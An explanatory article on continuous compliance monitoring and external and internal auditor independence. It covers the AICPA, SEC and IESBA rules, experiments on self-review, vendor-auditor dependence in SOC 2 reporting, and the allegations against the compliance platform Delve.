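# Continuous Automated Compliance Monitoring and the Independence of Human Auditors

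## What are continuous compliance monitoring and auditor independence?

Continuous compliance monitoring uses software to test, daily or even every minute, whether an organisation follows the law and its own rules, such as spending limits and security policies. Auditor independence is an auditor's freedom from anything that would bias their judgment of the organisation they check. The two are connected because auditors now work with the output of monitoring software, and sometimes help design the software, but must still give their own opinion.

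An external auditor is an outside accountant whose opinion third parties, such as shareholders and lenders, rely on. An internal auditor is an employee or contractor who checks the organisation for its own board and managers. Outside accountants also write SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls over security and related matters such as availability and privacy. A business will often ask a cloud provider for one before signing a contract to store customer records there. A related problem in AI safety, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems.

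### From a yearly sample to every transaction

Internal auditors have typically tested controls on a cycle, perhaps months after the events, according to *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors. A control is any step meant to keep the organisation within its rules, such as a second signature on large payments. To test this control, the auditor picks some of the year's large payments, checks each for a second signature, and generalises from that sample to the rest.

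How much sampling misses depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a company made 2,550 purchases in a year and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 50 of the purchases broke a rule, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 30%. If only five did, the chance is about 89%. A sample of that size can show whether a control mostly works, but it is a poor way to find a single thief. Auditors therefore choose more large or unusual items, which helps only if they can tell beforehand what an unusual item will look like.

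The figure of 2,550 comes from a real audit. In Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), published on the blog of a company that sells process-mining software, auditors from the City of Vienna describe testing every purchase order from 2019. Process mining reconstructs the path of each purchase (order, approval, invoice, payment) from the time-stamped records that business systems already keep. The auditors still used sampling afterwards, to look closely at cases in which the software had found something irregular. They believed this approach improved the audit, though that is their own impression, reported on a vendor's site, rather than a measurement.

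In *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP*, Singh and Best (2015) built a prototype and ran it over a large set of supplier payments from an international manufacturer. It reported several anomalies that the company's internal auditors had missed when they examined the same data by conventional means, though these were not necessarily fraud. Testing a full population removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but not the other ways of missing a problem. The prototype tested only for certain schemes, those involving shell companies or suppliers unaware of the deception, and it could not detect anything that happened outside the accounting system.

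"Continuous" usually means at regular intervals rather than without pause. The IIA suggests that an auditor might test for duplicate invoices every day, payroll every pay period and company purchase cards every month.

### One rule, step by step

Most companies have some form of the rule that nobody may both create a supplier in the accounting system and approve that supplier's invoices. An employee with both powers can invent a supplier, send a bill in its name and approve the bill. *Segregation of duties*, a guidance page from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, gives nearly this pair of tasks as its first example of work to divide between people, and lists fake vendors among the risks of not doing so.

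The software first needs a data feed. The simplest feed lists users and their permissions, which shows who could break the rule. A fuller feed adds the log of who created each supplier and who approved each invoice, so it also shows who actually broke it.

Microsoft's *Set up segregation of duties* explains how an administrator creates a segregation-of-duties rule in the company's finance and operations software. The administrator selects two duties, rates the severity of the risk when one person holds both, describes that risk, and records any mitigation, such as a monthly review by a manager. Saving the rule does not check whether anyone already holds both duties. The administrator has to run a separate validation for that, and until then anyone who has both keeps them.

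The permissions test needs no threshold, since a person either has both powers or does not, but a test on the log usually needs one. Suppose the company wants an alert only when the same person created the supplier and approved an invoice above $1,000. A lower limit would produce more false positives, which are alerts about items that turn out to be in order. A higher limit would miss more fraud, and a thief who learns any limit can stay under it, for example by splitting the theft into $990 invoices. Someone has to choose the limit, and that choice determines which invoices are flagged for everyone who relies on the alerts.

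Suppose an employee moves from purchasing to accounts payable and keeps her old permissions. When the administrator assigns the new role, the software shows an error message. If the conflict between her old and new permissions already exists, a check of existing users adds it to a list of unresolved conflicts as an alert.

Microsoft's *Identify and resolve conflicts in segregation of duties* describes two options for the administrator: deny the role, or allow it and type a reason for the override. The software does not assess whether the reason is a good one. A person has to find out whether the employee is covering for a colleague for two weeks, and whether she has approved an invoice from a supplier she created. If she has, someone also has to check that the supplier has a real address and that the goods arrived.

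In the last step, the software records the overrides on a separate page, where an auditor can read them months later. The auditor might find forty overrides with the reason "business need", which they would not see from a dashboard that shows no open conflicts.

According to the same Microsoft page, the check on user assignments does not cover people who get their roles through Active Directory domain groups, a common way to grant access to a whole team at once. If our employee got her new role that way, the software would log no conflict. A clean list therefore shows only that no user the software tested broke the rule as written, and someone may still be able to pay a fake supplier.

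### Origins

Continuous auditing is older than the software that companies now buy for it. Groomer and Murthy, in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code in a company's own programs that capture information of interest to an auditor as the programs run. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a Bell Laboratories paper from October 1989, described a system for auditing large databases. Vasarhelyi and Halper described it more fully in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018). Bell Laboratories built the tool for AT&T's internal auditors, who faced very large systems that left no paper to inspect.

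Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explains how it worked. Copies of ordinary management reports went over a network to a separate audit workstation, where software extracted figures called metrics: the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious errors, the total amount billed. The software then compared the metrics through relationships that ought to hold between them. For a billing system, one such relationship was roughly:

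dollars billed = value of invoices received − value rejected by error checks ± change in the value of invoices held back

An alarm appeared if the two sides differed by more than the threshold for that day or week. The developers tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. A later phase was to place audit modules inside the billing system, closer to what Groomer and Murthy proposed.

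Vasarhelyi proposed that, with the auditor's knowledge built into the system, software could repeat daily a test that auditors used to perform once a year, and the auditor would step in only for exceptions. But Vasarhelyi also thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good alarm thresholds, and that auditors came to understand a system more deeply when they, and not a systems analyst, wrote down its rules. The last point suggests that automation does not necessarily reduce auditors' knowledge, and that it may matter a lot who does the automating.

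### Whose system is it?

The AT&T work led to a scheme with four levels of alarm. The first and lowest concerned faults in the audit system itself. The second went to operating managers, the third to the auditor, and the fourth to both the auditors and top management, to warn of a serious crisis. The same software was already alerting both managers and auditors, two jobs that now have separate names.

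Continuous monitoring is the automated, ongoing checking of transactions and controls by managers, who are responsible for the checks and act on the results. Continuous auditing is the automated, ongoing collection and testing of evidence by an internal or external auditor. The IIA fits both into its "three lines" model. The first line is the managers who run operations and own the risks, and the second is functions such as compliance and risk management, which watch and challenge the first. Both lines do continuous monitoring. The third line, internal audit, does continuous auditing and also tests whether management's monitoring works.

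The difference lies in ownership, and nothing in the code need reveal it. If the finance department runs the supplier rule each night and strips out excess permissions, that is monitoring. If internal audit runs the same rule on its own copy of the data, to see what finance has missed, that is auditing. People in the field mix up the words freely. Alles, Brennan and colleagues, in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2006, reprinted 2018), report on a pilot at Siemens with the company's IT audit department, and their subtitle calls the same thing "a Continuous Auditing System". (The pilot's main practical trouble was floods of alarms, which the researchers tackled by ranking the alarms and sending each to a person with the right role.)

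Loose wording matters because monitoring and auditing can overlap for ordinary reasons. Internal auditors sometimes write a test, run it a few times, find it useful and hand it to management to run from then on. The IIA encourages this but warns that the auditors must not end up owning the monitoring, because that may impair their independence. The previous edition of its guide, *Continuous Auditing* (2015), referred to "a fine line of distinction" here. It also stated that monitoring and auditing do not overlap in the basic arrangement, where auditors hand nothing over. By 2025 the guide said only that overlap can be avoided.

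There is also a financial incentive to reduce duplicate testing. Boards and senior managers tire of three sets of people reviewing the same controls, and the IIA says internal auditors may cut back tests that duplicate management's monitoring where management monitors a process thoroughly from end to end. Auditors use the term "reliance" for accepting someone else's work or system as evidence and doing less testing as a result. The IIA suggests that auditors first check whether the monitoring is reliable enough by reviewing the anomalies it found, what management did about them, and who can change the system's settings. This advice is sensible, and it matters most when both sides use the same product, because a flaw such as the domain-group gap would then hide the same problems from management and the auditor, and agreement between their checks would provide very little assurance.

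### Skill, skepticism and independence

People who worry that automation will weaken auditors may have any of three losses in mind, and the remedies differ.

Skill is the ability to do the checking. One useful measure of it is verification capacity, a person's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work that would have exercised it. For example, an auditor may join the profession after her firm has automated the testing of payments. She is independent of the client and skeptical enough to be suspicious of a run of spotless results. But she has never traced an invoice by hand from order to bank transfer, so she lacks the skill to turn her suspicion into a finding.

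The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, defines professional skepticism in its standard *AS 1000* as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. An attitude is hard to observe, so in practice skepticism shows in what the auditor chooses to investigate. The best-known threat to it in automated monitoring is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system reports and miss what it does not flag. An auditor with thirty years of experience tracing invoices and no stake in the client can still work through the alert list, close each item correctly, and never ask why one warehouse has produced no alerts since March, even though he could have found out in an afternoon.

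Independence concerns the auditor's position as well as their state of mind. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that an auditor who is enrolled in a federal programme, such as one for small business loans, should not audit that programme. Even if the auditor is skilled and suspicious, neither those qualities nor more training would remove the problem, so somebody else has to do the audit. GAO asks its own auditors and analysts to attest to their independence every two weeks.

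These concepts overlap somewhat. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), ties independence to objectivity, which it says rules out undue reliance on technology as well as on people. On that reading, the veteran who trusts the alert list too much has an objectivity problem, and arguably an independence problem, although nobody has paid or pressured him. It is still useful to distinguish the concepts because the problems have different remedies. Training might restore a lost skill, and presenting alerts differently might revive skepticism, but the only remedy for a financial stake in the client is to remove it.

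### What threatens independence

IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is the auditor's freedom from influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. This third party is hypothetical and need not be an accountant, but knows the relevant facts and can weigh them. An auditor whose judgment is uncompromised can still lack independence in appearance. The appearance requirement exists because outsiders who rely on the audit opinion cannot observe the auditor's state of mind, and auditors may be poor judges of what has influenced them.

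The code, which IESBA counts as adopted, used or referenced in more than 130 jurisdictions, sorts the threats into five kinds. Monitoring software most directly raises the self-review threat, which is the risk that auditors will not judge fairly what they or their firm built or decided. If an accounting firm sets the $1,000 threshold in the supplier rule and later gives an opinion on the company's payment controls, it is reviewing its own decision. This is true even if a different team at the firm chose the number, because the definition also covers colleagues' work. *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024*, a summary from the US Government Publishing Office, lists a similar threat for government auditors, in which an audit organisation prepared the data it is now auditing.

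Self-interest is the plainest threat, as when the auditor owns shares in the client or depends on its fee. Familiarity grows slowly, and after nine years with the same finance team, an auditor may accept "business need" in the override log without question. Undue influence is pressure from outside, as when a finance director hints that the firm will lose the account unless it removes a finding from the report. The American government standards use that phrase, while IESBA classifies such pressure as intimidation. IESBA's remaining category, advocacy, covers the accountant who promotes a client's position so strongly that they lose their objectivity.

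An accountant who finds a threat has to judge whether the imaginary third party would accept it. If not, the accountant has to remove its cause, apply a safeguard such as an additional reviewer, or decline the work. The rules forbid some services to audit clients regardless of this judgment.

Unlike external auditors, internal auditors are paid a salary by the organisation they check, and no safeguard will change that. The IIA therefore defines their independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to do its work without bias, and calls the individual auditor's unbiased attitude objectivity. IESBA's term "independence of mind" is close in meaning to the IIA's "objectivity". An internal auditor can fully meet the IIA's definition of independence and still be unable to give the opinion that an outside lender wants.

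## When does working with a monitoring system cost an auditor independence?

External auditors have to judge their client's controls, so they should not act as one of those controls. It is hard to say when an auditor's test becomes a control.

An auditor can lose some independence when a company comes to rely on the auditor's monitoring as one of its own controls, because the auditor then has to assess their own work. For example, a company may have a rule that nobody can both create a supplier and approve its invoices. Usually, an auditor checks the payment log once a year and reports any breaches. The company deals with them and depends on its own staff to prevent more before the next audit. Suppose instead that the auditor runs the test every night and sends the results to accounts payable, where staff hold each flagged payment until someone has looked into it. Within a few months, the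 staff rely on the list. A manager who used to review new suppliers every Friday stops because the list is quicker and catches more. At the end of the year, the auditor has to decide whether the company's payment controls work, and the main control is now the auditor's own nightly test.

An auditor starts to lose independence when the client's own process depends on the results of the auditor's test. Frequent testing does not cause this by itself. An auditor could check payments every night and store the results unread until December, without the payment staff ever knowing. But if switching the test off would let more bad payments through, or force the client to buy a replacement, the test has become one of the client's controls.

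Auditors should tell clients about the problems they find, but continuous auditing can make this awkward. In *Auditors' Perceptions of the Triggers and Obstacles of Continuous Auditing*, Aladwey and El Sayad (2024) review earlier work and describe how the software finds errors early enough for auditors to correct them before the next round of tests. The auditors then test data they have corrected themselves. The review cites advice from Amin and Mohamed (2016) that auditors should not keep alerting managers to irregularities. Taken literally, this would require an auditor to stay silent about an ongoing theft for months, which no client would want.

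### Three sets of rules

The most direct rules on monitoring are in the *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for accountants in the United States. The code distinguishes "ongoing evaluations" of controls, which are routine operations built into the client's business processes and performed in real time, from "separate evaluations", which are done periodically to check afresh whether the controls work. Accountants may generally perform separate evaluations for a client they also audit. If they perform ongoing evaluations, they lose their independence, and no safeguard can restore it.

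The AICPA's reason is "management participation", meaning that the accountant has taken over part of a manager's job. This threat is different from self-review, although the same nightly test can create both. A firm might reduce the self-review threat by having a separate team run the test, but the firm would still be doing the client's work.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the rules for auditors of companies that file accounts with it, mainly those listed in the United States. Under Rule 2-01, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the SEC first considers whether a service gives the accountant and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has accountants audit their own work, makes them act as managers or employees of the client, or makes them advocates for the client. The rule also bans specific services, including any "decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring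 function", but does not define ongoing monitoring. The ban applies throughout the audit and engagement period, so a firm cannot run the monitoring for part of the year and hand it over just before the audit begins.

IESBA's international code has a two-part test for self-review. The firm first asks whether the results of a service will affect the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements. It then asks whether the audit team will evaluate or rely on what the firm did. If there is a risk of both, there is a self-review threat. For a "public interest entity", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers, the firm must refuse any service that might create such a threat, regardless of safeguards. For other clients, the firm may be able to reduce the threat, for instance by having people outside the audit team perform the service.

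The table gives the short answers for an external auditor whose client uses software to monitor its payments.

| May the external auditor… | AICPA | SEC | IESBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the client's alerts as evidence? | Yes | Yes, subject to the general test of independence | Yes |
| enter the settings? | Yes, in off-the-shelf software, if the client chose them | Probably not, if the system matters to the financial statements | Public interest entity: no, if self-review might arise. Others: perhaps, with safeguards |
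| design the rules? | No, if the system bears on what the firm audits | No, unless the results will clearly fall outside the audit | As for settings |
| host the system? | No | Not named separately | No |
| operate the monitoring? | No | No | No, if the firm takes responsibility for it or performs part of a control |

### From reading alerts to running the system

An auditor who reads the client's alert list is collecting evidence, and IESBA confirms that receiving and keeping a client's data in the course of an audit does not make the firm a manager. But if the client asks the auditor to go through the list each week and mark the false positives, an auditor who agrees is clearing transactions. AICPA lists reviewing new loans as part of the client's approval process among the activities that impair an accountant's independence. IESBA's example of reviewing and approving changes to employees'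 data access privileges is even closer to the supplier rule. An auditor does this when deciding that an employee who moves from purchasing to accounts payable may keep her old permissions for two weeks.

An auditor's independence can depend on who chose the threshold for alerts. The AICPA allows an accountant to configure off-the-shelf software for an audit client, which it defines as entering the features and settings that the client selected. An accountant may therefore enter a $1,000 limit for alerts, provided that the client chose it. The permission does not cover writing new code to make the software do something its vendor did not provide for. The SEC has no equivalent permission. It forbids "designing or implementing" a system that generates information significant to the financial statements, and entering the settings is hard to distinguish from implementing.

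A finance director may also ask what limit the auditor would use, hear "most companies your size use $1,000", and enter it. Formally, the client has made the decision, and AICPA allows auditors to advise on how to use software. To make this more than a formality, both AICPA and IESBA require a competent person at the client to take responsibility for the decision. That person may well argue with the auditor at a large company, but at a company with two bookkeepers, the auditor has effectively chosen the limit.

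Designing the rules goes further, because the auditor decides how the system will process data and what it will report. Under the AICPA's code, this impairs independence if the system is a financial one, which includes any system used to carry out controls over financial reporting. For work on other subjects, the same rule covers any system that the accountant will examine. A firm that designed a cloud provider's access monitoring therefore cannot write the SOC 2 report that covers it. This section of the code has been in its current form since January 1, 2022, according to *Independence threats hidden in technology services*, an article from the Virginia Society of CPAs (VSCPA).

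None of the three codes is the strictest in every case. For a small private company, the IESBA code may let an audit firm design a financial system if the client makes the decisions and staff outside the audit team do the work, while the AICPA code does not. For a listed company, the IESBA code would bar the firm from even entering the system's settings if it might then have to review its own work.

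AICPA objects to a firm having sole custody of a client's records because the firm is then maintaining the client's control over them. This applies even if the firm only hosts the records and doesn't choose any rules or read any alerts. The auditor may keep a copy as evidence, but the client's own records must be complete without it. Continuous auditing could blur this distinction. For example, if the client deletes its alerts after 90 days, the auditor keeps them for five years, and the client starts asking the auditor for old ones, the auditor's working file has become the client's archive. AICPA also expects a firm to close the client's access to a shared portal within a reasonable time after the engagement ends, but an engagement that renews every year may have no obvious end.

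An auditor who operates the monitoring loses independence under all three codes, though the codes differ slightly in how much help they allow. IESBA says a firm may help with monitoring controls as an internal audit service, provided that the client stays responsible and the firm performs no part of the control itself. AICPA would not allow the same help once it became routine and was done in real time.

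### Where the rules leave gaps

An external auditor may run a nightly test purely for the audit. The AICPA code does not count extending the audit's scope as an internal audit service, even when the testing exceeds what auditing standards require. But the code leaves unclear whether the auditor remains independent if they share the results each morning and the client starts to depend on them. Under the nearest provision, an accountant loses independence if managers use the accountant's work as the "primary basis" for asserting that their controls work, but a client could depend heavily on the nightly results and still have some other primary basis.

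Ongoing and separate evaluations were easier to tell apart when a periodic check took a team two weeks. Software can repeat a "separate" evaluation every Monday with almost no effort. The AICPA tells accountants to consider how often they perform the service and how significant the controls are, and warns that a separate evaluation can become a routine operation. It does not specify a number of tests per year, and probably could not set a sensible one, because a weekly test that nobody acts on is less of a control than a quarterly test that stops payments.

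A firm cannot avoid the independence rules by licensing its software to the client and having the client run it. Under AICPA's rules, licensed software must not perform an activity that would impair independence if the firm performed it directly. IESBA likewise applies its rules on services to firms that sell or license technology that provides those services. It is harder to determine how much responsibility the client takes for a tool that it did not write and may not understand.

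### Who would pay for continuous assurance?

Continuous assurance extends continuous auditing by having the auditor report conclusions to outsiders as events happen or soon after, perhaps every week. In *Feasibility and Economics of Continuous Assurance* (2002), Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi asked who would demand such a service and who would pay for it, and connected the answer to independence.

A bank that has lent money on condition that the borrower keeps $5 million in cash might want continuous monitoring so that it learns within days if the balance falls below that amount. Shareholders would like earlier warning of trouble, but each would prefer that the others paid for it. Managers have the most immediate use for monitoring because it also catches duplicate payments and thefts, and they control access to the data. So the most likely buyer is management, whose conduct the auditor is supposed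 to judge.

Clients also pay for ordinary audits, but the law requires many of them to buy one, whereas weekly assurance is optional. If a firm earns $500,000 a year from a client's audit and $300,000 from continuous assurance, a finance director who dislikes a finding can cancel just the assurance contract, without having to explain a change of auditor. The auditor knows this when deciding whether to press the finding, and so has a financial reason not to.

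The cost of building the system may add to the pressure. Aladwey and El Sayad cite Warren and Smith (2006) on the need to adapt continuous auditing software to each client's systems. A firm that has spent heavily on one client's software can recover the money only by keeping that client. If the bank paid the auditor instead, the auditor would depend less on the borrower's goodwill, although the borrower could still obstruct access to its data. Researchers have run experiments on changing who pays the auditor. Payment and self-review are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. A firm paid by a bank could still be auditing its own nightly test.

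### Do auditors judge their own systems too kindly?

Self-review rules are based on the assumption that auditors are less objective about their own work. The experiments on this are older than most monitoring software, and their results conflict. Barr-Pulliam (2019), in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*, summarises three of them. Plumlee (1985) had internal auditors design a control system for a hypothetical company and then review either their own design or someone else's. Those who reviewed their own design thought the controls were stronger and the malfunctions less serious. Church and Schneider (1992) found that earlier design work had no significant effect on later audit work. Brody and Kaplan (1996) found that internal auditors who had made an initial budget decision tended to uphold it at the final stage, despite new information that called for a change.

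In Barr-Pulliam's own experiment on continuous auditing, 188 internal auditors read a case instead of using software. In the case, a divisional vice president at a furniture manufacturer would miss an annual bonus unless he manipulated the division's earnings. In one version, automated software audited the division continuously, most recently yesterday. In the other, auditors came every three years, most recently a year ago. The case also described the internal audit department's assurance work (audits) and consulting work (such as developing new software) as either separate or combined. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely the vice president was to adjust the numbers, and answered yes or no when asked if they would report it.

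The study's 188 participants thought manipulation least likely when auditing was continuous and the roles were separate. Separating the roles also made them more likely to say that they would report it. Continuous auditing did too when the manipulation was a real business decision, such as cutting spending to raise this year's profit. When the vice president changed an accounting estimate instead, neither continuous auditing nor separate roles made a significant difference to reporting. Each of the eight versions of the case had only about 24 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

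This is some evidence for keeping the roles apart, but it does not test self-review. The participants had not built the monitoring tool, and the case did not say that their department had. They learned only whether the department separated or combined its two kinds of work. In an article for the Wisconsin School of Business, Barr-Pulliam says that the real conflict arises when one unit builds the system and then audits with it, and that this is very common when companies develop the technology themselves. An experiment closer to Plumlee's, in which auditors set alert rules and later examine what those rules missed, would test self-review more directly.

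It is also unclear whether the lower ratings are good news. Barr-Pulliam reads them as a sign of deterrence, because managers who expect to be checked soon have less reason to cheat. But participants who thought manipulation less likely were also less willing to report it. If continuous auditing persuades auditors that cheating is rare, some of them may become slower to report the cheating that remains. The vice president in the experiment was hypothetical, so we can't tell from the ratings whether participants were right to believe in deterrence or were complacent. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, a replication that varied whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for managers, found a consistent pattern in the ratings but has the same limitation.

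Participants risked nothing by saying they would report. A real internal auditor who reports a vice president may have to work with that person for years, so the people who say they would report in a questionnaire are not necessarily the ones who would do so at work. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups informative, but it does not show how many auditors would actually report.

The Egyptian survey asked external auditors directly about their independence. Aladwey and El Sayad sent questionnaires to 192 auditors and analysed 95 complete responses, just over half of them from the Big Four accounting firms. Respondents scored seven possible threats to independence under continuous auditing from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), and the researchers converted the scores into average ranks, where a higher number means a more important threat:

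| Possible threat | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Unclear role in continuous auditing | 4.59 |
| Auditing data that the auditor had corrected | 4.32 |
| Designing the client's systems and controls | 4.26 |
| Access to the client's systems | 4.03 |
| Pressure from stakeholders' expectations | 3.83 |
| Fees for the service | 3.80 |
| Long tenure with the client | 3.28 |

The two clearest cases of self-review rank second and third, ahead of fees and tenure, which fits the argument from the nightly test. The top answer fits the gaps in the rules, although the researchers connect it to particular problems in Egypt, where the line between auditing and consulting is often unclear.

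The differences are small, however. If respondents had no shared view, the average rank of each of the seven threats would be 4, and six of the seven are within 0.6 of that. Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), is about 0.05 when calculated from the survey's published test statistic. The rankings as a group differed from chance, but the auditors hardly agreed with one another. The ranks also don't measure severity, since an auditor who thought all seven threats trivial could produce the same ranking as one who thought them all grave.

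The survey also did not compare auditors who practise continuous auditing with auditors who do not, so it cannot show whether the practice reduces independence. Independence in appearance does depend on opinion, but the opinion that matters is an informed outsider's, and these respondents were auditors judging their own profession. Their low ranking of fees is particularly hard to interpret, because it may mean that fees do little harm or that auditors, who earn their living from fees, are poorly placed to notice the harm.

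## What happens when the monitoring vendor also brings in the auditor?

In the market for SOC 2 reports, the software vendor that sells a client a platform to monitor its controls often also introduces the accounting firm that examines them. An auditor can have no ties to the client and still depend heavily on the vendor, which may have promised the client a quick report.

A SOC 2 report describes the company's systems, lists its controls and the auditor's tests of each one, and gives the auditor's opinion. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's April 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the opinion gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. State law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to do this work. Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they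 need someone else to sign the opinion.

Vanta, one of the platforms, reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in spring 2026, according to Fortune. Dozens of vendors now compete, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's February 2026 article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

### From subscription to signed report

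Suppose a software company with 30 employees wants to sell to a hospital, and the hospital asks for a SOC 2 report. The company subscribes to a vendor's monitoring platform and connects its cloud account and staff directory. The platform reads the settings in each, such as whether every account needs a second login step, and shows the results on a dashboard. The vendor also supplies a list of controls and some template policies, so it has shaped what the auditor will see before any auditor is involved. If the vendor's own services fall within the examination, the vendor may count as a "responsible party". The auditor must then be independent of the vendor as well as the client, according to *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy.

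When the company needs an auditor, some vendors offer a directory of firms. A typical entry, Sprinto's *CertPro CPA LLC*, lists the accounting firm's credentials and the regions it serves. Other vendors refer the client to a firm in their network. The referral creates a self-interest threat even if nobody pays for it, because the auditor gains a client and hopes for more.

Suppose an audit firm issues 300 reports a year at $4,000 each, and 270 of them come through one monitoring vendor. Each client provides about 0.3% of the firm's income, so the firm can easily afford to lose any one of them. But the vendor controls 90% of the income. If a client complains about a bad report, the vendor can send next year's 270 clients to another firm. A check for dependence on any single client would not detect this dependence on the vendor.

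The company may buy the audit in a package with the software. The vendor then sets the audit fee, and some contracts let it change the fee without asking the auditor. This lets the vendor influence how many hours the auditor can spend. The AICPA's code requires the auditor to set the fee, though a firm that knows the platform well may factor in the time saved. If a payment between the firm and the vendor is really a referral fee, the auditor may also have to disclose it in writing to the company being audited, but not to the hospital that will rely on the report.

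The auditor then logs in to the platform to examine the evidence. This is faster than asking the company for screenshots, but the vendor now controls access. The Journal of Accountancy describes contracts that make the auditor pay the vendor to see evidence, set a deadline for the work, or let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. Any of these terms can unduly influence the auditor. Some contracts also forbid the auditor and vendor from disparaging each other. If the auditor discovers that the platform marks accounts as protected when they are not, this clause could deter them from telling the client.

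Finally, the auditor signs the report and the vendor advertises the result. If the vendor guarantees a "100% pass rate", the auditor must also answer for that claim, because the AICPA's code makes firms responsible for how third parties promote their services.

Some vendors provide the auditor themselves instead of referring clients to one. Thoropass combines a platform with its own CPA firm and assigns the auditor on the first day, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile. The same business then earns money from both the software that monitors the controls and the opinion on whether they work. The AICPA's guidance does not treat this as an automatic breach of independence, but an auditor whose network includes the vendor has to consider the vendor's interests and its relationships with the audit clients when judging independence.

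### The accounting profession's warnings

In the February article, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group criticised high-volume reports. Sean Linton, who chairs the group, said vendors were trying to dictate how accountants do the examination without understanding the standards accountants must follow. Terry O'Brien, another member, said you could compare any five reports from some providers and find only the client's logo different. The article also warned that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, which means taking the client's word.

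A high volume of reports is a warning sign because it can leave examiners too little time for each one. If a firm has five examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it signs 1,000 reports in that year, it can spend nine hours on each. For a report with 80 controls, that is less than seven minutes per control, including the time to write the report.

The critics have a commercial interest. They work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, and the AICPA, which publishes the magazine, represents accountants. The article gives no figures on how many SOC 2 reports are poor. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the technology properly, but she gives no figures either. The complaint about identical reports is easy to check, since anyone with five reports can compare them.

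After the articles appeared, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) applied the code to contracts between auditors and vendors. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA's ethics committee clarified the independence rules for this type of engagement from June 15. The working group has been writing material for people who read SOC 2 reports, and the AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center" whose members could display a badge.

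Peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect its work, may do more. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the AICPA sent to reviewers in May 2026. The AICPA told them that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, since a boilerplate report can look thorough until someone compares it with another. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers may select about five engagements from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would be grounds for calling the engagements "nonconforming". The firm might then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews on June 1.

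Peer review covers only firms that enrol in it. Pawlicki says that CPAs who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled, and people who falsely present themselves as CPAs, are violating state law. The state boards that license accountants are responsible for dealing with them. Jeff Cook, another member of the working group, said people should report to those boards any firms that ignore the standards.

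### The Delve case

Delve is a compliance platform founded by two students who dropped out of MIT in 2023. It joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that the company had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, but that their audit reports were still valid.

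In March 2026, an anonymous author published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an analysis of the leaked files, on the newsletter site Substack. The author claims to work for a company that used Delve's platform, and alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sentence comes from the description of the client's systems. The client is responsible for that part of the report, and clients who adopt the same template will use the same words.

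Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II reports, in which the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, here usually three months. According to DeepDelver, the auditor's part of all 259 stated that the auditor could not test one control because there had been no security incidents, with the same word missing from the sentence each time. All 259 also stated that no customer had left and no key employee's role had changed significantly. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for three months, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

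DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's opinion before the client had described its systems or signed anything. In a few cases, someone seems to have typed test values such as "sdf" as the company's name, and the result was still a draft audit report. One client had written its own detailed description of its systems, but its report had the same tests and conclusions as the rest.

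Other allegations rest more on DeepDelver's account of being a client. DeepDelver says that Delve offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and created evidence of security training for employees who had done none. During the sales call, the price allegedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000, which included an audit against a second security standard and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if Delve had spent all $6,000 on the penetration test, it could have paid the testers only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never happened.

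Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the central allegations. The company says that it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit. It also says that some overlap between reports is normal because many clients use the same controls, and that the report templates came from the auditors.

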